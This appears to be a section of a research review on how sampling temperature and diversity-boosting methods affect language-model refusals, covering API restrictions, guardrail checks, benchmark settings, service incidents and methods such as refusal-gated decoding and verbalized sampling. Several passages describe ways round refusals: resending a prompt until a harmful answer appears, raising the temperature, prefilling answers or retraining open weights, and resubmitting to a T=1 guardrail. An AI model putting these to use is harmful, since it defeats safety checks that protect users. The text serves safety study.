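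Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, can choose its temperature, so being a reasoning model is not enough to explain why GPT-5 has no temperature setting. One user on OpenAI's forum gave that explanation, and another rejected it. A likelier explanation is that developers sample answers at a particular temperature during reinforcement learning, so the reward shapes the text that the model produces at that temperature. Developers would then have less reason to expect good results at other temperatures.

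Fixed settings also help with watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens so that software can recognize the text as machine-written. Anthropic warns on a support page that text from several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic does not give watermarking as a reason for removing the settings.

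None of these explanations mentions refusals. Documentation is good evidence of what a company allows and recommends, but not of whether a fixed temperature makes answers safer. Finding that out would require measuring the same model's harm rates at several temperatures, which outside researchers can no longer do for the newest Claude models.

A fixed temperature also leaves the any-of-K risk in place, because users can still send the same prompt many times.

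### When the requested temperature is not the real one

Developers often reach a model through another company's software, which may handle temperature differently. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's API returns an error. A researcher who tried to compare T = 0 with T = 1 on this model through OpenRouter would sample at T = 1 both times. The results would differ only by chance, and the researcher might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model.

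According to the model card for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek's API converted the requested temperature before passing it to the model. It multiplied values up to 1 by 0.3 and subtracted 0.7 from values between 1 and 2. DeepSeek explains in the card that many users leave the API at its default of 1, which the conversion turned into 0.3, the setting the company considered best for the model.

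| Temperature requested from DeepSeek's API | Temperature the model used |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 |

DeepSeek's API guide recommended a temperature of 1.5 for creative writing, which under this conversion meant the model was sampling at 0.8. The recommendation was therefore less risky than it appears beside the breakdowns described earlier, many of which began at or below T = 1.5. A study that ran this version through the API "at T = 1" is also not comparable with one that ran the downloaded model at T = 1.

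Restrictions can also affect safety software. NeMo Guardrails, a tool from Nvidia, can use a language model to check whether a user's message or a draft answer is acceptable. It ran these checks at T = 0.001 to get consistent verdicts, but OpenAI's reasoning models did not accept that setting. *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* (Pouyanpi, 2025) removes the temperature from requests to these models, so the checks run at T = 1.

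This fixes the error but may make the verdicts less consistent. Suppose the checking model assigns a 90% probability to blocking a borderline message and 10% to allowing it. At T = 0.001 it blocks the message practically every time. At T = 1 it lets the message through about once in ten tries, and a user who keeps resending it will probably succeed within seven tries. How often this happens depends on how many messages are borderline, which Pouyanpi did not measure.

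### What developers of open models recommend

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can set any temperature, but most developers suggest one. The table lists recommendations for well-known models released in 2025.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Recommended truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | 0.15 | none given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 to 0.7, ideally 0.6 | none given |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0.6 | none given |
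| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.6 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.7 | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 | none given |
| gpt-oss | 1 | top-p 1, which removes nothing |

All of these recommended temperatures are at or below T = 1, but they vary widely, and the type of model doesn't explain the differences. Among the reasoning models, the recommended temperature is 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and 1 for Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A temperature of 0.6 also affects models differently, because a model whose probabilities are already concentrated loses little variety.

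When developers give reasons for their recommendations, the reasons concern output quality. DeepSeek recommends its range to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text, so it is guarding against temperatures that are too low as well as too high. The Qwen3 card warns against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition and worse performance. The cards don't include the comparisons behind the developers' judgements.

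Howard and colleagues' tests at T = 1.5 and T = 2 therefore used temperatures well above those that developers of open models usually recommend. The tests are still relevant to safety, because nobody can enforce a recommendation once the weights are public. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model can raise the temperature, loosen the truncation and sample thousands of times at little cost. They can also write the start of the model's answer or retrain the model to stop refusing, and both methods can raise compliance far more than temperature does.

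### Temperatures in safety tests

Many safety benchmarks test models at a lower temperature than people use in practice. MLCommons, an industry consortium, ran version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 at T = 0.01 and acknowledged that a higher temperature might produce more unsafe answers. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, specifies greedy decoding, and JailbreakBench queried models at T = 0.

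A temperature of 0.01 raises the odds between two tokens at T = 1 to the power 100. If a model's first token leads to a refusal 51% of the time at T = 1 and to a harmful answer 49% of the time, the refusal's share rises to about 98% at T = 0.01. If the split at T = 1 were 99% to 1%, the harmful answer would practically never appear. A test at this temperature therefore mostly measures whether the model's most likely answer is harmful. The test is easy to repeat, which helps testers compare models and check each other's results, but it misses prompts for which a harmful answer is only the second most likely.

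This omission may not matter much for the average answer, since Xie and colleagues and Broadwater found only small changes at or below T = 1. It matters far more for repeated requests, because a prompt with a 1% risk at T = 1 looks safe at T = 0.01, however many answers the testers collect.

The new API restrictions make these protocols impossible to follow for some models. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, can't be run at T = 0, so testers have to use T = 1. If an older model was tested at T = 0, a difference between the two models' scores could reflect temperature as well as safety training. The simplest remedy is to rerun the older model at T = 1 while it is still available. This also brings the test closer to ordinary use, because T = 1 is the default in all three companies' APIs.

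### Two faults in live services

At T = 1, even a good model occasionally picks an unlikely token, and providers try to prevent this. Around May 2025, Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors when using software tools. A cutoff of 0.99 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 1% of the probability at each step. Without a cutoff, a 500-token answer could include up to five of these tokens on average, though usually fewer, because the model is nearly certain at many positions.

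Software faults have twice made deployed systems choose much less suitable tokens. In one case, on 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users rambling nonsense. According to OpenAI's incident report, the problem was in the step where the system chooses tokens, which it represents as numbers. A change meant to improve the service had introduced a bug that made the system choose slightly wrong numbers on certain configurations of graphics chips, producing words that made no sense together. OpenAI fixed the bug by the following day.

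Anthropic's case was subtler and lasted longer. In a public postmortem in September 2025, the company described three overlapping bugs, two of which affected the choice of tokens:

- From 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
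- A second change, also deployed in late August, exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips. The system used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this sometimes returned the wrong ones. The most likely token could drop out of consideration entirely.

The compiler problem had an earlier symptom at T = 0. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at that setting, and it added a workaround. Engineers later removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. A developer who chose T = 0 for safety could therefore have received a token that true greedy decoding would never pick.

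Neither incident was a test of temperature. Raising the temperature never changes how the tokens are ranked, whereas these faults could rank a bad token above a good one or remove the best one. A low temperature does not protect against this, because it makes the system pick the top-ranked token even when that token should not be ranked first.

The incidents offer some evidence about what happens after a model chooses a bad token. ChatGPT's answers became incoherent, presumably because it kept choosing wrong tokens. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, and the company attributed this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. A single bad token may therefore do less damage to a capable model than to the older and smaller models that broke down at high temperatures. The postmortem doesn't report how often Claude recovered. It gives the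 share of requests affected by the third bug, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, but no comparable figure for the two token-selection bugs.

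## Trials of methods that seek diversity without weaker refusals

Raising the temperature adds randomness to refusals as well as to stories. Researchers have tried to get more varied output without weaker refusals by changing the sampling method, the prompt or the model's training. Most of them measured only diversity and quality. They tested refusals in the main experiments for only two of the six methods described here, refusal-gated decoding and verbalized sampling.

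### Checking for a refusal before sampling

A model's greedy answer shows whether it would normally refuse, so a program can check that answer before it uses a high temperature. The obvious way is to write out the whole greedy answer, return it if it is a refusal and otherwise start again. This makes ordinary requests take almost twice as long. Howard and colleagues shorten the check in a method they call refusal-gated decoding:

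1. Before deployment, the developer collects phrases that open the model's refusals. The researchers combined standard phrases with 2 to 20 more that they learned from each model's answers to a separate set of prompts.
2. For each request, the program writes the greedy answer one token at a time and compares it with the list. "I" could still become "I cannot", so the program continues. "Sure" matches nothing, so it stops.
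3. If the text grows into a complete phrase from the list, the program finishes the greedy answer and returns it.
4. If the text stops matching, the program throws the greedy tokens away and samples a new answer at the high temperature.

If the program kept the greedy tokens, every sampled answer would start with them. Discarding them and starting again gives these prompts exactly the same distribution as ordinary high-temperature sampling. The check takes little computation because the program processes the prompt only once and usually stops after one to three greedy tokens.

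At T = 2, on the same seven models and 2,650 prompts as before, the gate raised the average share of greedy refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. Writing out the full greedy answer first did no better. On prompts that the models did not refuse, the gate increased the median delay by 2.2% to 4.3%. These answers had at most 128 tokens, so the relative delay should be smaller for longer answers.

The gate helps more against repeated requests. The table shows how many refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries at T = 2, and how many greedy refusals the gate missed.

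| Model | Any of ten, ordinary sampling | Any of ten, with the gate | Refusals the gate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.1% | 11.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.6% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 20.3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.2% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

When the gate detects a refusal, someone who resends the prompt gets the same refusal every time. Nearly all the remaining failures come from refusals that the gate misses. About 63% of these opened by deflecting the request or objecting to it, without a standard refusal phrase. When the gate missed a refusal, the program sampled a new answer, which was usually still a refusal. For Qwen2.5, the gate missed a fifth of the refusals, but only about a fifth of those were replaced by an answer that was not a refusal.

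A faster version uses a classifier on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and skips the greedy check when the classifier is confident. This cut the extra delay to 0.5% or less, but for six of the seven models the researchers computed the internal activity in advance, so those timings exclude that step. They built the classifier into the running system only for Llama, where the delay was 0.2%.

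### What the gate leaves unprotected

The gate preserves the model's mistakes about when to refuse. If the greedy answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, the program samples freely and the gate gives no protection. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the gate repeats that refusal on every try.

In results pooled by the benchmarks' labels, the gate raised the average share of harmful prompts refused at T = 2 from 79.7% to 84.1%, slightly above the 83.2% for greedy decoding. It also lowered the share of harmless prompts answered from 89.2% to 87.7%. The model refuses more often overall because the gate stops most refusals from turning into answers but does not stop the reverse.

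Howard and colleagues also tried choosing the decoding method from the prompt alone. A safety classifier flagged prompts that looked harmful, and the program used greedy decoding for those. Two such classifiers, Shieldstral and TPC, preserved about as many refusals as the gate did. But on JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar subjects, they also caused the program to use greedy decoding for 40% to 77% of the prompts that the models were willing to answer. Users asking harmless questions about sensitive subjects would often lose the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide.

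SafeDecoding, tested on Llama 3.1, uses a second, safety-tuned model to steer the first two tokens of a response. At T = 2, the combination refused 93% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 76% for the gate. However, it answered only 34% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, while the gate answered 86%.

The study's four main measures do not include diversity. The gate adds no variety, and on prompts that pass it, users get ordinary high-temperature output, including its false statements and broken text. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also leave the gate out. A user who rewords a refused request gets a new greedy answer, which may not be a refusal.

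### Raising the temperature only where errors are unlikely

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) presents selective sampling, a method that makes a similar choice at every token. It picks the most likely token where a mistake would spoil the answer and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a model works out the price of a pair of football boots. The most likely token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while sampling 30 leads to 105.

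They define the risk of sampling after a text x as

risk = R(x) − average of R(x followed by v)

The average is over the tokens v that the model might sample next. R is 1 if completing the text greedily gives the right final answer, and 0 if it doesn't. If the greedy completion is right and sampling has a 30% chance of choosing a token that leads to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.3.

Computing this for every token would be far too slow, so they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. To find out which positions were risky, they took mathematics problems that the model had solved under greedy decoding, tried several likely next tokens at up to 300 positions, completed each version greedily and checked the results.

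They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of mathematics problems, sampling 25 solutions to each problem. It did about as well as min-p up to T = 0.5, and gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity at higher temperatures. Their diversity score counts distinct word sequences among the correct solutions, so rewording could account for much of the gain.

Training for selective sampling requires tasks with answers that a program can check, which rules out most fiction. The classifier also learns only from problems that greedy decoding gets right. When a model is confidently wrong, switching to greedy decoding repeats the error.

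The listed tests cover mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but not refusals. A developer could in principle redefine R as 1 when the answer remains a refusal, and train the classifier on harmful prompts. It might then catch answers that begin as refusals and later turn harmful, but the mathematics results don't show how well this different classifier would work.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

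A user can also ask for variety directly. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes replacing a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The user can then pick one at random or according to the stated probabilities. The prompt can also ask for answers below a set probability, and lowering that limit produced more unusual answers.

The method needs no access to a model's weights, token probabilities or temperature, so it is one of the few options for the newest Claude models, which developers can use only at a fixed temperature.

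The paper attributes mode collapse partly to a bias in the people who rate answers. If they prefer familiar text, the reward contains a term b · log π_ref(y), where b is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + b/β. In this exceptional case, tuning affects equally good answers the way lowering the temperature does. If b equals β, tuning squares their probabilities, as a sequence-level temperature of 0.5 would.

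The researchers tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. When a base model scored one answer as more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 42% to 47% higher. But typical text may also be clearer or better organized, so some of this preference could reflect real quality.

On this account, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical set, which is more varied. The table shows embedding-based diversity scores averaged across the tested models. Higher scores mean more variety in meaning.

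| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities | Reasoning, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a list of five answers, without the probabilities that verbalized sampling adds, provided about 60% of the gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. People who compared pairs of texts saw the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling.

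*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the target when asked for as many answers as it could give, up to 100, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. Asking for many answers in one reply therefore seems to matter more than asking for probabilities.

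The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality scores given by a judge model by about 4 points for smaller models and 3 for larger ones, where most methods scored in the 60s. When the model reasoned before writing its list, quality hardly changed. Longer lists gave more variety but lower quality. The method combined well with a higher temperature. For poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, it balanced diversity and quality better than single requests or plain lists.

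Verbalized sampling also recovered much of the variety lost in tuning. With single requests, the diversity score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 15, two thirds of the base model's score.

### How far its safety and accuracy tests go

Asking a model for unusual answers could weaken its refusals, because a harmful answer to a harmful prompt is unusual. To test this, the researchers gave six models 353 harmful prompts from StrongReject.

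| Prompting method | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| One answer per request | 98.2% |
| List of five | 97.2% |
| Five with probabilities | 97.5% |
| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 97.8% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 97.9% |

They conclude that the differences are not statistically significant and that the method does not work as a jailbreak. For example, when they asked one model how to start a forest fire, it produced a list of differently worded refusals.

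The test rules out a large loss of safety but not a moderate one. Non-refusals rose from 1.8% to 2.5% with the basic method, or from about 38 to 54 replies out of 2,118 if each model gave one reply per prompt. Chance could easily produce this gap, but by a rough calculation the figures are also consistent with a near doubling of the non-refusal rate. The comparison varies only the prompting method, so it does not show what happens when a user also raises the temperature. A reply that lists five answers also has five chances to include a harmful one.

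In another experiment in the paper, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Only 34% of its solutions were wrong with single requests, compared with 89% with reasoning and verbalized sampling. The request was harmless, but the result shows that this kind of prompt can draw out answers that a model otherwise tends not to give. It would therefore be worth testing whether such prompts also weaken refusals of disguised harmful requests, which models refuse less reliably than direct ones.

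The researchers tested factual accuracy on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer each. On average, the answer that a model rated most probable was right 32.9% of the time with the basic method, compared with 31.0% for single requests. Some models were less accurate with the basic method, including Qwen3 235B, which fell from 41.6% to 38.1%.

The result applies only to users who take the top answer. If a question has one right answer and the model gives five different answers, at least four are wrong. For more than half of the questions, none of the five was right. The score also counts "I don't know" as an error, so it cannot show a rise in invented answers.

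The method works much better on questions with many right answers. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only two states. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 states and gave California five times. Across 40 such questions, the average share of valid answers that the models found rose from 10% to 67%, while the share of their answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. When the models gave plain lists instead, they found 64% of valid answers, with the same loss of correctness.

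### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Prompting works around a narrow distribution, whereas a change in training could prevent it. The usual KL penalty rewards both variety and closeness to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight in Soft Preference Learning, which maximizes

average r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy, which is high when the answers vary. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the tuned model's answers are likely under the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective, and raising α alone strengthens only the reward for variety.

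They also derive a version that, like DPO, learns directly from pairs of answers. If raters preferred y to y′, the loss is

−log σ(α · log[π(y)/π(y′)] − β · log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)])

When α is twice β, half as large a lead in log-probability gives the same loss, so training makes the model less certain. In theory, the result matches ordinary DPO at a sequence-level temperature of α/β.

The first comparison of the methods used a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, generated with a tuned Mistral 7B. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At T = 1.4, its stories varied more but contained many non-words, and one ended in fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

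A larger test used 500 prompts with 16 answers each. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. On six of them, it also beat DPO with min-p, top-p and top-k. Quality still fell as α increased, but most of the text remained readable even at α/β = 11. With plain temperature sampling, DPO's answers were nearly always nonsense above T = 1.5.

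The extra variety helped with mathematics only when problems were hard and the model could make many attempts. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. On hard school problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Soft Preference Learning needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128.

Models trained this way were also less overconfident on multiple-choice questions. With α slightly above β, they were more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model. Huang and colleagues' ceiling on DPO has a related purpose, but it loosens training mainly where the reference model was uncertain, while a larger α loosens it everywhere.

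Soft Preference Learning also affects refusals, which the main experiments do not test. In theory, α/β = 2 takes the square root of a refusal's odds, as T = 2 does, and α/β = 11 would cut odds of 10,000 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The method also keeps text readable, so it could remove the accidental protection that garbled text gives at a high token-level temperature.

One of the quality measures gives indirect evidence about safety, because its scores come from a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data, which include ratings for harmlessness. Many harmful answers would probably have lowered the average score, but an average over 500 mixed prompts would not reveal a rare failure. A developer would also have to train a separate model for each value of α, and could not lower α for a single risky prompt.

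### Other changes to training and weights

The coverage-oriented loss functions of Verine and colleagues, described earlier, train a model to produce a wider range of outputs, and users then lower the temperature when they need precision. This could help safety if the provider fixed a low temperature for risky uses, but anyone with the weights could still sample from the broader distribution at T = 1. The tests covered programming, stories and multiplication, so they do not show whether the added coverage includes harmful answers.

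Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, avoid retraining with a method called selective layer restoration. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and tuning changes the numbers in each of them. The method replaces one continuous block of layers in the tuned model with the same layers from the base model. This leaves the model's size and speed unchanged.

To choose the block, they used a task that is quick to score, such as asking for a random whole number from 0 to 5. For that task, they measured quality as the total probability of the six valid digits and diversity as the entropy among them. They tried every possible block and, among those that kept at least 90% of the tuned model's quality, chose the one with the highest diversity. The search took between 30 minutes and an hour on one GPU, while retraining a model of this size for diversity can take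 about three days. The chosen block had 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

They then tested the hybrid models at T = 1, with min-p, on creative writing, questions with many answers and mathematics problems that the tuned models had failed. They report consistent, substantial gains in diversity while quality remained high, and further gains when they combined the method with other sampling or prompting techniques. The method requires the base model's weights, so only developers and users of open models can use it.

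The listed tasks don't test refusals, which is a serious omission here because the restored layers lose all the effects of tuning, including any safety training. In Qwen2.5 7B, the method restores the last 16 of 28 layers. Howard and colleagues found that "sorry" first becomes this model's most likely next word at layer 22 or 23, both of which are restored. The refusal may be determined earlier than that, and the remaining tuned layers may be enough to preserve it. Tests with random digits can't show whether they are, so the method needs to be tested on a standard set of harmful prompts before it is used.

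### Comparing the methods

| Method | What changes | Diversity gained | Quality or other cost | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-gated decoding | sampling, per prompt | none beyond the temperature's own effect | 2.2% to 4.3% more delay; answers slightly fewer harmless prompts | yes: 98.3% preserved at T = 2 |
| Selective sampling | sampling, per token | better balance than min-p at high temperatures | accuracy still falls as temperature rises; needs a trained classifier | none in the listed tests |
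| Verbalized sampling | prompt | 1.6 to 2.1 times that of single requests | 3 to 4 points of quality in the basic version; longer replies | yes: 97.5% refused, against 98.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning | training objective | better trade-off than heated DPO on nine of nine pairings | gradual loss of quality; retraining | none in the main experiments |
| Coverage-oriented loss | training objective | story recall up from 8.9 to 12.6, or from 8.1 to 19.0 | precision steady in one model, down from 77 to 60 in the other; retraining | none in the tests described |
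| Selective layer restoration | weights | substantial on three kinds of task | small, according to Zhang and colleagues | none in the listed tests |

The diversity figures come from different models, tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Newer work still focuses on diversity and capability. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce varied answers on demand, mainly so that later reinforcement learning has more to explore. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens to call up different kinds of answer. It criticizes most evaluations for measuring diversity or quality in isolation, and it measures diversity and capability together, but it does not measure refusals.

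Combining a method that adds variety with one that protects refusals is an obvious next step, but the combinations could fail in ways that separate tests would miss. The gate returns a refusal only if the model's greedy answer is one, so it can't return one if restoring layers removes that refusal. With verbalized sampling, the reply to a harmful prompt may begin as a list and contain a refusal in every item, as in the forest fire example. A gate that checks the opening tokens for "I'm sorry" could misclassify that reply as an ordinary answer, discard it and sample again at the high temperature.
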